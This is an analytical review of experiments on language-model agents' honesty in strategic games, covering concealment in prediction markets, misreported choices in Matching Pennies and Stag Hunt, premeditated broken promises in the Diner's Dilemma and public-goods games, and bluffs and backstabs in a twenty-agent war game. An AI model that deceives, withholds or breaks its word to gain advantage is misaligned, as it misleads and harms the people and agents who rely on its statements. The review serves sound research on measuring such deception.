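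An agent loses nothing by revealing its fact on its last turn, but the traders in the first two positions showed little or no extra openness then. Comments were more revealing in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the three possible lengths of a market. In nine-round markets, this was true even of round 6, when the agent speaking still had another trade to make. The same position always trades in those rounds, so the position may explain the pattern rather than the round numbers. Neither explanation fits an agent that plans around its own final trade.

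### Why comments did not improve prices

Allowing public comments did not detectably change how close the final price came to the truth. The experiment was large enough to detect an average effect of about 7 per cent of the standard deviation in the error, so any average effect is probably smaller than that.

Theory predicts that comments will have no effect, because trading alone should reveal all the private information. In the harder versions it did not. The typical market gave the correct answer a probability of only 0.73 in the second-hardest version and 0.5, no better than chance, in the hardest. Any trader in the hardest version could have learned the fact it was missing from one truthful comment by either of the others. Either the comments didn't contain that fact, or the traders who read them didn't believe it or couldn't use it.

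Some benefit may still have gone undetected, because the estimate averages over all four versions, and the typical market in the two easier ones was already close to the right price. The hardest version remained difficult for newer models. In April 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro brought the price close to the truth in every market of the second-easiest version, but in only 17 per cent of the hardest. Two thirds of the hardest markets ended near 0.5.

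### Silence and lies need separate counts

Suppose a trader in the easiest version knows that its own fact is true and otherwise has only another trader's comment to go on. If the other trader withholds its fact, the first trader should put the chance of "yes" at 0.75. If the other trader truthfully reports a true fact, the estimate should rise to 1. If it lies by saying that the true fact is false, and is believed, the estimate moves in the wrong direction, to 0.5.

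Withholding and lying also call for different remedies. A listener who notices that a trader has said nothing about its fact can ask, or can treat the silence as a clue. A successful lie leaves no such clue, so the listener needs another source to detect it.

A single scale hides the difference between withholding information and lying about it, so the rise in concealment after agents read the earlier results could come almost entirely from more withholding. The statistical method assumes that whatever moves comments from revealing to withholding also moves them from withholding to lying, by the same factor. The paper calls the combined measure "deception", which is a strong word for a trader that says nothing about its private information in a competitive market.

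### Lying about a choice already made

An earlier experiment counted evasion in the opposite way. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 models play simple two-player games. The model chose option A or B, then sent a free-form message to the other player, who chose next. The private information was the model's own choice. Because the model chose before writing, a false message couldn't be a promise it later broke. The prompts didn't mention deception.

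Taylor and Bergen counted a message as a misreport only if it clearly named the option the model had not chosen, so a message such as "I've made my decision, good luck" would not count. In the trading experiment, a similar comment would count as withholding, which would raise the measure of deception. Rates from the two studies therefore can't be compared, even roughly.

The main game was Matching Pennies, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Eleven of the 18 models misreported significantly more often in this game than in one where every payoff was zero. Eleven also misreported more when the message came before the other player's choice than when it came too late to affect it. These are good controls, because a model that mixes up its options should do so about equally often in every condition.

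The highest rate of lying in Matching Pennies was about 50 per cent, the rate at which a listener learns nothing from a message. An opponent who knew that a player lied 90 per cent of the time could believe the opposite of what the player said. Taylor and Bergen note that an ideally rational player would lie half the time against an equally rational opponent, but they consider their evidence too weak to show that the models reasoned this way.

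Models also misreported their choices in the Stag Hunt. In 244 trials, a model chose the safe option and then claimed to have chosen the cooperative one, while in 66 trials it did the reverse. Aumann expected Ann, a player in his version of the game, to claim the cooperative option even when she had chosen the safe one.

Models that scored higher on two reasoning tests generally adjusted their misreporting more to the incentives, with correlations between 0.5 and 0.6 where the relationship was significant. Reasoning-trained versions of two models also misreported more in Matching Pennies than the ordinary versions. Most of the 18 models are now old, and results from newer ones are mixed. In the adviser experiment, both reasoning and ordinary models added the bias to the state. Traders with higher scores on the intelligence index tended to conceal more in three-round markets and slightly less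 in longer ones.

### How far to trust a language-model judge

Language models can cheaply label thousands of messages for researchers to count, and Taylor and Bergen give a useful estimate of how reliable those labels are. A person who didn't know the experimental conditions and GPT-4o mini, which was not among the tested models, each labelled the option that every message claimed. They agreed on about 93 per cent of 12,960 trials. A second person then labelled the 846 disputed cases, agreeing with the first person in 611 and with the model in 223. In the other 12, all three disagreed.

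That is good agreement on an easy task, since the judge only had to find an A or a B. The judge in the trading experiment had to decide whether a comment about prices and probabilities disclosed a particular fact. "I see reasons for optimism" might be a hint, an evasion or a remark about someone else's trade. That judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was also one of the traders, so it classified some of its own comments.

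When lies are rare, even a low error rate can greatly inflate the count of them. Suppose 1,000 comments include 20 lies and 500 cases of withholding. A judge that correctly labels every lie but mislabels 5 per cent of the withholding as lying will count 45 lies, 25 of them wrongly. If harder markets also produce more convoluted comments, the judge's error rate may rise with difficulty and look like a change in behaviour.

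Scoring programs that don't use a language model can also make mistakes. In the adviser experiment, the program initially read "Interval 7" as the number 7. After the hint, at the smallest bias, GPT-5.5 had stated the exact seven-interval equilibrium in 80 per cent of its messages, but the program reported only two intervals. The researchers found the mistake by comparing the wording of each message with the theoretical intervals. The same approach would suit the trading comments. A fixed rule could score those that state the fact outright, and people could check a sample of the rest, particularly those the judge called lies.

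### What the payoff instructions contribute

All three experiments tell the models about payoffs, so the instructions themselves might produce the dishonesty. *Truthful AI Advisors* tested this with a neutral prompt, a prompt that told the model to maximise its own payoff, and a prompt that stressed accurate and honest communication. Informativeness hardly changed, but it would also stay the same if a model switched from reporting "0.62" to reporting "0.50", so this comparison can't show whether the honesty prompt made messages more truthful. At a bias of 0.01, nearly every report was the state plus the bias, and a third of those reports came from the honesty prompt. With no bias, every model reported the state exactly. A stated conflict of interest was therefore enough to make the models exaggerate, even without an instruction to maximise anything.

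*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* compared a prompt that told agents to maximise their payoff in the current round with one that told them to maximise it over all rounds. Concealment was about the same under both. Because both prompts made profit the goal, the comparison can't show how the agents would have written without that instruction.

Adding "Remember that lying is morally wrong" significantly reduced misreporting in eight of the 18 models Taylor and Bergen tested. It eliminated misreporting in GPT-4 Turbo, but Llama 3 70B still misreported at a fairly high rate. The reminder may have worked better than the adviser's honesty prompt because it mentioned lying directly, or because naming the wrong option is more obviously a lie than sending a number that is slightly too high.

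### Do listeners discount a biased speaker?

These experiments provide much less evidence about listeners. The adviser's receiver was a program that had already seen many messages alongside the true states, an advantage few real listeners have. Taylor and Bergen assumed a listener who believes what it reads. The trading agents read one another's comments, but the study measured prices rather than how each comment changed a reader's belief.

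A direct test would send the same message, "the state is 0.62", to many language-model receivers and tell only some of them that the sender wants an action 0.12 too high. The difference between the two groups' answers would measure how much receivers discount the message because of the sender's bias. Repeating the test with other biases would show whether receivers adjust to the size of the bias or just become generally suspicious.

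To choose the correct discount, however, a receiver needs to know how the sender behaves as well as what its incentives are. Subtracting 0.12 recovers the truth from a sender that adds its full bias, but turns an honest report of 0.50 into 0.38. The sender's behavior may also depend on what it believes about the receiver. When Taylor and Bergen made the other player's knowledge explicit in a follow-up with Llama 3 70B, the model misreported less often in Matching Pennies.

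## Experiments in which agents announce an action before taking it

Researchers can easily check whether an agent kept its word, but a broken promise is harder to explain because the agent may have wanted to exploit the others, wanted to help them, or changed its mind.

### The Diner's Dilemma

Five diners agree to split the bill equally, then each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. The cheap meal is worth 5 and costs 2, and the expensive meal is worth 10 and costs 8. A diner's payoff is the value of its own meal minus a fifth of the total bill.

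| Orders | Payoff for ordering cheap | Payoff for ordering expensive |
|---|---|---|
| All five cheap | 3.0 | – |
| Four cheap, one expensive | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| One cheap, four expensive | −1.8 | 3.2 |
| All five expensive | – | 2.0 |

A diner that switches to the expensive meal gains 5 in enjoyment and adds 6 to the bill, but pays only 1.2 of that increase. It therefore ends up 3.8 better off whatever the others order, while each of the others loses 1.2. If all the diners switch, each gets a payoff of 2 instead of 3.

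Suppose the diners announce their orders first. A promise to order the cheap meal is not self-committing, so in a single meal the others have no reason to rely on it. They can believe an announcement of "expensive", but it doesn't help them, since the expensive meal is their own best order whatever the others order.

### Promises that the experimenters wrote

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* tested nine models on the Diner's Dilemma and five other games, in groups of three, four and five. Two of the five, like the Diner's Dilemma, give each player two options. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, everyone suffers a large loss unless somebody volunteers, but each player would prefer that someone else did. In the El Farol Bar game, going to the bar is worthwhile only if fewer than half the group go. In the other three games, each player picks a number from 0 to 5, which represents fish caught from a shared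 lake, tokens paid into a common pot (Public Goods), or effort on a project that rewards everyone according to the lowest effort any player makes (Weakest Link).

Each scenario contained only one language model. The experimenters told it, for instance, that it had publicly announced it would order the cheap meal and that two of the four other diners had done the same. They then asked for its actual order and brief reasoning. They tested the possible combinations of announcements and took the most common of five answers as the model's decision.

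On average, the models departed from the assigned announcement in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. Qwen3-30B did so least often, at 29.4 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash most often, at 68.2 per cent.

Each option came up equally often as the assigned announcement, so an agent that ignored its announcement would break it half the time in a two-option game and five times out of six in a six-option game, however it chose its actions. This baseline averages 66.7 per cent over the six games, which is exactly GPT-5 mini's rate. The overall average is lower, so the announcements seem to have influenced some of the models.

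In the Diner's Dilemma, for example, GPT-5 ordered the expensive meal every time, so it kept its word when the experimenters had assigned it the announcement "expensive" and broke it when they had assigned it "cheap". It broke 50 per cent of its promises.

### Who gains from a broken promise

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* sorts broken promises into four types by their effect on the agent and on the group, assuming everyone else keeps their word. The last column shows how often the models broke a promise in each way when the scenario allowed it.

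| Type | Agent's own payoff | Outcome for the group | Rate when possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | rises | no worse | 72.9% |
| Selfish | rises | worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | does not rise | better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | does not rise | no better | 19.3% |

The most common type is also the least troubling. Suppose three agents are fishing in a lake that collapses if they catch more than 9 fish in total. The model has announced 2 and the others have announced 4 each, so the lake will collapse if they all catch what they announced. If the model catches 1 instead, the lake survives and the model earns 1 rather than 0. Few people would object to this, but it counts towards the 56.6 per cent.

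In the Diner's Dilemma, announcing the cheap meal and then ordering the expensive one is always selfish, and the reverse switch is always altruistic. In groups of five, Llama-3.3-70B broke 60 per cent of its announcements, slightly more than GPT-5, but its switches were mostly altruistic while GPT-5's were mostly selfish. Llama switched to the cheap meal every time the experimenters had assigned it the expensive one to announce, but switched to the expensive meal only one time in five when they had assigned it the cheap one.

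"Sabotaging" is a harsh label for some of the cases it covers. An agent that promises to volunteer and then doesn't may be betting that somebody else will. This is classified as win-win if another player had announced that they would volunteer, and as sabotaging if nobody had.

### What the models wrote about their promises

GPT-5.1 rated the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises on a five-point scale. A score of 1 means the agent didn't mention its announcement, 3 means it acknowledged the change neutrally, and 5 means it reasoned strategically, for example about whether the others would keep their word. The paper concludes that most models usually break promises without "verbalized awareness" of doing so.

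Its own counts support this only weakly. Of the explanations, 49.6 per cent scored 1, and another 4 per cent mentioned the announcement without acknowledging any departure from it. Two small models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, produced 45 per cent of the explanations that scored 1. Only four of the nine models scored 1 or 2 more than half the time.

A model's failure to mention its promise is also poor evidence that it overlooked the promise. The prompt asked for brief reasoning, and a model that considers the promise irrelevant has no reason to mention it. In one published example, Qwen3-30B argues for keeping its promise to catch no fish and concludes that 0 is best, but the recorded catch is 5. Either the model contradicted itself or the records pair this explanation with the wrong catch.

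A more basic objection is that none of these models had promised anything, although a line in the prompt said that they had. The paper argues that models willing to break an assigned promise would probably break their own, but this doesn't follow. People generally feel more bound by promises they chose to make, and a model may try to stay consistent with text it has written. Models could also break their own promises more often than assigned ones, since a model that writes its own announcement can choose one it never means to keep.

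### Agents that make their own promises

Shi and colleagues let the agents write their own announcements. Five agents play one of the same six games for ten rounds. In each round they plan privately, announce an action in a fixed order, act, and rate one another's trustworthiness. The models are GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick, called GPT, Claude and Llama from here on.

In the first set of experiments, one model played all five agents in a group. Every combination of model and game had 20 groups, or 1,000 individual decisions. The table gives the percentage of announcements that agents broke and, in brackets, the share of broken announcements that were premeditated.

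| Game | GPT | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 97 (100) | 27 (98) | 98 (100) |
| El Farol Bar | 49 (32) | 37 (74) | 99 (100) |
| Fishing | 74 (54) | 54 (89) | 10 (28) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29 (4) | 62 (44) | 66 (87) |
| Public Goods | 26 (92) | 20 (92) | 88 (95) |
| Weakest Link | 15 (76) | 0 | 25 (75) |

Models often break promises they have made themselves, but results vary so much between games that a single honesty rate for each model makes little sense. Across the six games, Claude ranged from 0 to 62 per cent, GPT from 15 to 97 and Llama from 10 to 99. Llama was the most reliable in the fishing game and the least reliable in the other five.

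Some of this variation fits the theory. In Weakest Link, a promise of full effort is self-committing, because an agent does best by matching the others' effort. All three models kept their promises more often there than in the Diner's Dilemma, where a promise to order the cheap meal is not self-committing.

The figures in brackets are the rate of stated premeditation:

stated premeditation = broken promises where the announcement already differed from the private plan ÷ all broken promises

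A broken promise counts as premeditated if the agent already planned to order the expensive option when it announced "cheap", but not if it planned to order the cheap one and switched after hearing the others. Across all 18 combinations, about four fifths of broken promises were premeditated.

The rate depends on the game as well as on the model's intentions. In the Diner's Dilemma, nothing the others say can change an agent's best order, so the agent usually keeps to a plan made in advance. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, an agent that hears nobody else volunteer has good reason to reconsider. GPT's rate in that game was only 4.5 per cent, which suggests that it was mostly reacting to what it heard.

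Agents also sometimes kept their word after planning to break it. In 22 per cent of its El Farol decisions, Claude announced something different from its plan and then did what it had announced. In another 27 per cent, it announced something different but followed the plan. Claude's written plans therefore didn't reliably predict what it would do, whatever they reveal about its real intent.

### What changed over ten rounds

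Across the 18 combinations, agents broke an average of 70 per cent of their promises in the first round and 44 per cent in the last. A few combinations accounted for most of the decline.

Claude broke every promise in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma but only 6 per cent in the second, because it stopped promising to order the cheap meal. It kept ordering the expensive one, and its payoff stayed at 2.00. In Public Goods, GPT and Claude both began by breaking nearly every promise and ended by breaking fewer than one in ten. Judging by their payoffs, the GPT agents were by then contributing almost nothing, while the Claude agents were contributing about two of their five tokens each.

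Other groups learned more slowly or not at all. In the first round of the fishing game, all 20 groups of Claudes emptied the lake after 95 per cent of the agents had broken their promises. By the last round, 41 per cent broke them. GPT's promises in the Diner's Dilemma stayed almost worthless, as did Llama's in the El Farol Bar game. GPT's promise-breaking in the Volunteer's Dilemma rose from 10 per cent in the first round to 33 per cent in the last.

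The Volunteer's Dilemma also produced the clearest collective failure. In the first round, 98 per cent of the Llama agents announced that they would volunteer, but none did in any of the 20 groups, so every agent lost 5. Presumably each expected another agent to volunteer.

These trends are weak evidence about how agents protect a reputation. The instructions don't tell the agents how many rounds they will play, so they have little reason to give up a gain now for the sake of later rounds. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the move towards honesty may come from simple habits that depend on the prompt rather than strategic learning.

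### A 98 per cent rate of promise-breaking that hurt nobody

In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT agents broke 96.7 per cent of their promises and Llama agents broke 98.4 per cent. The GPT agents promised cheap meals and ordered expensive ones, so each earned 2.00. The Llama agents announced expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, and earned 2.99 on average, almost the most each diner can earn when all five earn the same.

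No Llama agent exploited another, but neither the number of broken promises nor the trust scores distinguish the Llama agents from the GPT agents. The Llama agents gave one another an average trust score of 1.07 out of 5, slightly below the GPT agents' average of 1.17. The Llama agents rated one another near the bottom of the scale even though they were getting nearly the best shared outcome.

Announcing "expensive" had no obvious benefit for the Llamas, since it gives the others no reason to order cheap. At the El Farol Bar, they announced that they would go and then stayed at home, so nearly everyone earned 0, although two of them could have gone and earned 10 each. Announcing a visit might keep others away, but an agent with that aim should then go. This seems more like a habit of saying one thing and doing the other than a strategy.

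### Trust in a partner that orders the expensive meal

Shi and colleagues also mixed models within a group. When Claude and GPT played together, nearly every agent ordered the expensive meal in every round and earned 2.00, but their announcements changed. In the first round, about nine in ten agents promised to order a cheap meal. By the fourth, according to Shi and colleagues, both models were truthfully announcing the expensive one, and average trust had risen from about 1.3 to 4.0.

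The higher scores reflect how well the agents could predict one another, not what they gained from one another, since nobody was any better off. A diner with a trust score of 4 still cost each companion 1.2 more per round than if it had placed a cheap order.

In the detailed results, this change is clear only where Claude was in the majority. In groups of four Claudes and one GPT that announced first, the Claudes broke 10 per cent of their promises over the ten rounds, and their trust in the GPT reached 4.06 in the later rounds. In groups of four GPTs and one Claude that announced first, the GPTs still broke 66 per cent of their promises, and Claude's trust in them rose only from 1.28 to 2.17.

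Predictability doesn't explain every trust score either. Scores were generally higher where agents kept their word, and highest, at 4.99, among the Claudes that never broke a promise in Weakest Link. But in the fifth round of Public Goods, the GPT agents kept 89 per cent of their promises and still gave one another only 2.08 on average. By then they were promising to contribute very little. An honest free-rider fits both ends of the trust scale, and the raters may have given more weight to the free-riding than to the honesty.

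### A lone Llama

A single Llama did badly in the Diner's Dilemma when the other four agents were Claudes or GPTs.

| The other four agents | Llama's position | Llama's average payoff | The others' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | announces first | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| Claude | announces last | −0.10 | 2.67 |
| GPT | announces first | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| GPT | announces last | 0.23 | 2.68 |

Speaking last didn't protect Llama, and there was no reason to expect it to. The last speaker knows more than the others only when it makes its announcement, because every agent hears all the announcements before it orders.

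Shi and colleagues attribute Llama's losses to its treating an announcement as a commitment and adjusting to it, while Claude and GPT treat it as cheap talk. On this account, Llama orders the cheap meal because the others have promised to, and then helps pay for their expensive ones.

The payoffs allow a check on this account. Because the diners split the bill equally, two diners' payoffs differ only when they order different meals, and then by 5. When Llama announced first in a group of Claudes, the average gap between its payoff and a Claude's was 2.60. Llama's rate of ordering the cheap meal must therefore have been about 52 percentage points higher than a typical Claude's, and the group's total payoff implies that the Claudes hardly ever ordered it. The same calculation for the GPT groups implies that Llama ordered the cheap meal in about 31 per cent of rounds and that the GPTs almost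 never did.

The promises don't fit the mismatch account. The Claudes grouped with Llama broke only 14 per cent of their promises and nearly always ordered the expensive meal, so most of the announcements Llama received from them were a truthful "expensive". The GPTs broke 79 per cent, so Llama mostly received false promises to order the cheap meal. If Llama lost because it believed promises, it should have lost more among the GPTs, but it lost less. In the all-Llama groups, too, each agent received four announcements of "expensive" and ordered the cheap meal anyway.

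A simpler explanation is that Llama tends to order the cheap meal whatever the other agents announce. That works well among other Llamas and badly among agents that order the expensive meal, whether or not they announce their orders truthfully. The warning about mixing models holds under either explanation, but telling every agent that announcements are not binding might not help Llama much.

When Llama announced first, its trust in the Claudes rose from 2.08 in the early rounds to 3.27 in the later ones, even though it was paying for their dinners. The design also didn't help it learn from its losses, because the prompt for the final order contains the agent's plan and everyone's announcements but no trust scores or earlier payoffs. Lessons from past rounds can reach the final order only through the plan.

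Some other mixtures had different results. In groups of two Llamas and three GPTs, the Llamas earned 4.38 each and the GPTs 1.53, a reversal that Shi and colleagues don't explain. The widest gaps were in the El Farol Bar game, although the paper's main text describes the differences there as minimal. When one Claude played with four Llamas and announced last, it earned 8.55 on average, while the Llamas earned 0.04. The Llamas said they were going but stayed at home, and Claude usually went. This didn't lower the Llamas' earnings, since the payoff for staying at home is 0 whoever is at the bar.

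### How much of the planning comes from the prompt

Experiments could encourage planned dishonesty by asking agents for an action and an announcement separately, or by telling them to maximise their own outcome. Shi, Zhang and colleagues examined this possibility in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* by removing the announcement stage and every reference to strategy or deception. Agents running on GPT-5.4 gathered resources in a simulated settlement and talked freely.

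Deceptive messages still made up about 29 per cent of messages among agents whose goals were fully aligned and 22 per cent among competing agents. Aligned agents have little reason to mislead one another, so some of these messages may have been careless inventions rather than attempts to deceive. Shi and colleagues report that fabrication increased as the settlement's resources ran down.

Whether agents premeditated their deception depended heavily on their goals. Aligned agents had about one round of premeditated deception for every four of impulsive deception, and the ratio was reversed among competitors. In 61 to 93 per cent of the premeditated rounds, the agents sent no deceptive message because they planned to withhold information instead.

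So the prompt in the announcement games probably doesn't create the planning, at least among competitors, but it does affect its form, because agents have to announce something. An agent that would rather not reveal its order in the Diner's Dilemma must still name one of the two meals. The experimenter may then record a premeditated broken promise where an agent allowed to stay silent would have said nothing.

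### Threats among twenty agents

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) studies announcements in a larger and more violent game. Twenty agents running on GPT-5 mini each manage industry and an army. Each has about five neighbours and can attack one per turn to seize its industry. The game lasts up to 40 turns, but everyone loses if the agents use up a shared biosphere. The instructions falsely say that green industry can restore it.

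In most runs, agents declare each turn whether they will attack on the next turn and, if so, whom. A declaration can turn out false in three ways.

| Declaration | What the agent then does | Type |
|---|---|---|
| "I will attack A" | attacks nobody | bluff |
| "I will attack A" | attacks B | diversion |
| "I will not attack" | attacks A | backstab |

The share of false declarations rose from 44 per cent when the prompt didn't mention lying to 65 per cent when agents were told they were allowed to lie. Diversions accounted for most of the increase, doubling from 17 to 34 per cent of declarations, while bluffs rose only modestly. Backstabs never exceeded about 2 per cent.

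Bhandary and colleagues call all of these lies, but without private plans to compare them with, we can only say that the agents didn't do what they announced. A turn passes between the declaration and the attack, and if the agent loses its army or the target builds a bigger one in that time, calling off the attack is prudent. The effect of permitting agents to lie is better evidence of intent, since permission doesn't in itself change anyone's army.

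The low figure for backstabs is a share of all declarations, but a listener needs to know what share of peace promises agents broke. If agents seldom promised peace, backstabs would be rare even if agents broke most of those promises. Diversions can do similar harm. For example, agent B hears its neighbour threaten A, concludes that it is safe this turn, and gets attacked.

In some runs, agents also saw a summary of how truthful each neighbour's past declarations had been. Bhandary and colleagues found that agents with these summaries made false declarations about as often overall, but backstabs became rarer. The groups still did better. The share of the biosphere left at the end rose from 40 to 54 per cent when agents weren't permitted to lie, and from 46 to 61 per cent when they were. Extinction, which had ended 13 per cent of runs, no longer occurred. The summaries may have helped listeners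 decide which threats to take seriously, but the experiment didn't measure what listeners believed.

Honesty and good outcomes did not go together here, as was also the case among the Llama diners. Permission to lie increased attacks by roughly 30 a run, yet more of the agents and more of the biosphere survived. Allowing declarations at all, compared with no communication about attacks, reduced extinctions from 40 to 7 per cent of runs, but it also cut the average share of agents that survived from 65 to 35 per cent.

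## Games in which agents must coordinate

In the Diner's Dilemma, an agent gains by breaking its word, but in a Stag Hunt all agents prefer the same outcome, so a few messages before they act should be enough to reach it.

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), four agents play a five-round stag hunt. Every agent broadcasts one word before choosing. Each gets 10 if all four hunt stag. An agent that hunts hare always gets 3, and an agent that hunts stag gets 0 if any other agent hunts hare.

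An agent should hunt stag if it thinks there is at least a 30 per cent chance that all three others will too, since 0.3 × 10 equals the safe payoff of 3. A lie can make that chance look higher than it is, even to a listener that weighs the evidence well. An agent trusts too much if it keeps hunting stag when the chance, given the evidence, is below 30 per cent, and is too cautious if it hunts hare when the chance is above that.

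El Mir and colleagues had four agents play a stag hunt, one each from the Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. When no agent was trying to mislead the others, all four hunted stag in 77 per cent of rounds. The study included no games without messages. It builds on an experiment by Madmoun and Lahlou, in which a one-word broadcast raised cooperation in the same game from 0 to 96.7 per cent.

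### Do messages make play steadier?

An agent that changes its action every round is hard to coordinate with. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (February 2026), Lore and Heydari tested whether messages reduce this problem in four small open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Pairs of agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The prompt presented the game in one of six ways, such as business competition or a friendship. In half the games, each agent sent the other a sentence before choosing.

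Lore and Heydari averaged the cooperation rate over all agents in each round, drew a smooth curve through the ten averages, and measured how far the averages lay from it. Messages significantly reduced this distance in 17 of 24 combinations of model and framing, and significantly increased it in none. For Qwen in the business framing, the distance fell from 0.41 to less than 0.01. For Falcon, which was already fairly steady, it fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

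However, the average cooperation rate can stay steady even if every agent keeps changing its action. If half the agents alternate between cooperating and defecting and the other half alternate in the opposite order, the average is 50 per cent in every round. In September, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) instead counted how often each agent changed its action from one round to the next, in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*. They kept the models and framings and added three games: a two-player Stag Hunt; Snowdrift, where each player does best by doing the opposite of the other; and Harmony, where cooperating is best whatever the other does.

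Across 19,200 pairs of agents, messages reduced switching from 63.8 to 18.9 per cent. Of 96 combinations of model, game and framing, 71 became significantly steadier and five became significantly less steady. The table averages the results over games and framings.

| Model | Switching without messages | Switching with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% | 11% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 92% | 18% |
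| Falcon 3 7B | 37% | 29% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32% | 17% |

Agents that chose at random with fixed odds would switch at most half the time on average, so Qwen and Granite were following a pattern. Without messages, 91.5 per cent of Qwen agents switched after every round, even in Harmony, where switching away from cooperation can only lose points. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may tend not to repeat their last answer, but did not test this. Most of the average effect comes from messages interrupting this habit in two small models, so the average is a poor guide to how messages would affect a model without the habit.

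All five reversals involved Falcon or Gemma in a friendship or team framing. The February study had a similar exception. When Lore and Heydari set the sampling temperature to zero, which removes nearly all randomness from a model's answers, Falcon and Gemma were perfectly steady in the friendship framing without messages but less steady with them. Message length also mattered in networks of 50 agents. One-word messages made Gemma less steady in two of the three kinds of network and Qwen in one, while full sentences did not significantly reduce steadiness.

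### Content or extra text

Messages also add text to the prompt, and any text might have steadied the models. To test this, Lorè and colleagues returned to recorded games with messages, replaced the latest message before each choice, and calculated how likely the model was to pick each action. If a model cooperates with probability p in one round and q in the next, the chance that its two choices differ is

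p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

The next table shows by how many percentage points each kind of text reduced this chance, compared with no text. Negative numbers mean more switching. The unrelated text consisted of remarks such as "The sky is blue."

| Text shown before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Agent's own message, labelled as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
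| Unrelated text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated text, labelled as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

Only Qwen became clearly steadier because of what the message said. A remark about the sky steadied Falcon as much as a real message did. Granite's switching fell by more than 70 points in the full games, but its partner's latest message had no effect on it here. Its steadiness in the full games may have built up from earlier messages and the play that followed them.

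Qwen was just as steady when the "partner's message" was really its own. This suggests that its steadiness didn't depend on information about its partner's plans, although two copies of one model may write similar sentences.

The models did compare messages with their partner's record. In a further test, Lorè and colleagues varied the partner's last action and had the partner declare either that it sought mutual benefit or that it would put its own score first. Gemma's expected switching was lower when the message matched the last action. Relative to the cooperative message, the selfish one raised expected switching by 12 points after the partner had cooperated and lowered it by 24 points after the partner had defected.

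### Steady play can be bad play

In Lorè and colleagues' Stag Hunt, two agents that always hunt stag get 5 each per round, and two that always hunt hare get 1 each. Two that switch together between stag and hare every round average 3 each. The stag pair and the hare pair both score zero on switching, but the hare pair earns less than the pair that switches every round.

Messages helped the agents reach the better outcome. Both agents hunted stag in 56 per cent of rounds without messages and 83 per cent with them, and average payoffs rose from 3.38 to 4.37. Nearly all the gain went to Qwen and Granite, while Falcon's average barely changed, from 4.12 to 4.14. The cooperative action was called "A" in all four games, so part of the improvement could have come from a tendency to settle on the first option.

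Neither measure of steadiness captures honesty. The GPT diners in the previous section would have scored as very steady, even though they promised cheap meals and ordered expensive ones round after round. The September prompts also instructed agents not to disclose their chosen action in messages, so most messages should contain no announced action to compare with the one the agent took.

### When one hunter always lies

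El Mir and colleagues next replaced one of the four hunters with an adversarial agent, one that the experimenters instruct or program to mislead or obstruct the others. Their adversary was a short script that broadcast "stag" but hunted hare in every round. They call such agents Byzantine, a computer science term for components that fail in arbitrary or malicious ways. The table shows how often the other three agents hunted stag.

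| Adversarial agents | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One, always hunts hare | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two, always hunt hare | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| One, hunts hare half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

A stag hunt succeeds only if all four agents join it, so a group with one agent that always hunts hare has a success rate of zero. The experiment's evidence comes from how the other three respond.

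Mixtral and DeepSeek agents switched permanently to hare after the first betrayal in every game where they had the chance. Qwen did so in 2 of 15 games and Llama in 3 of 13. Mixtral and DeepSeek earned 2.42 per round, while Qwen and Llama earned 0.45. An agent that is fooled once and then hunts hare for four rounds averages 2.4, compared with 3 for one that hunts hare throughout. The first lie therefore lowered earnings by about 0.6 per round, and continued trust lowered Qwen's and Llama's earnings by about 2 more.

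El Mir and colleagues report that agents notice the betrayal within a round but fail to adapt as a group. Every agent sees everyone's past words and actions, which makes the betrayal easy to notice. In the second round of one game, Mixtral identified in its written reasoning the agent that had said "stag" but hunted hare, and concluded that hare was the safe choice. In the fifth round of another, Qwen noted in its reasoning that one player had consistently hunted hare, but gave more weight to the group's repeated cooperative words, which it took as a possible sign of growing trust.

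The group could not recover the stag because it couldn't expel the adversarial agent or hunt stag without that agent. Hare was the best choice for each remaining agent whatever the others did, so adapting required no coordination. The "failure to adapt as a group" was two of the four models trusting too much, under a rule that let one player block everyone.

### Giving up too soon

If an adversarial agent hunts hare only half the time, the other three do better by always hunting stag. Each can then expect 0.5 × 10 = 5 per round, compared with a safe 3 from hunting hare. They averaged 2.37, less than if all three had kept hunting stag or all had switched to hare, because once some switched, those still hunting stag earned nothing.

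After a single betrayal, a listener can't tell whether an adversarial agent lies constantly or only occasionally. If the listener thought the two kinds equally likely at the start, the betrayal makes the constant liar twice as likely as the occasional one, which leaves a one-in-six chance that the adversarial agent will hunt stag in the next round. That is below 30 per cent, so it is sensible for the listener to hunt hare.

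Never returning to stag is harder to justify. An agent that hunts hare still sees what everyone does, so it can wait safely until the adversarial agent hunts stag, which would show that it isn't the constant liar. Returning would be worthwhile only if the probability that the other two would both return was at least 0.6, and a message beforehand could help them return together. Mixtral and DeepSeek's habit of switching permanently to hare was right against the constant liar but would be too cautious here.

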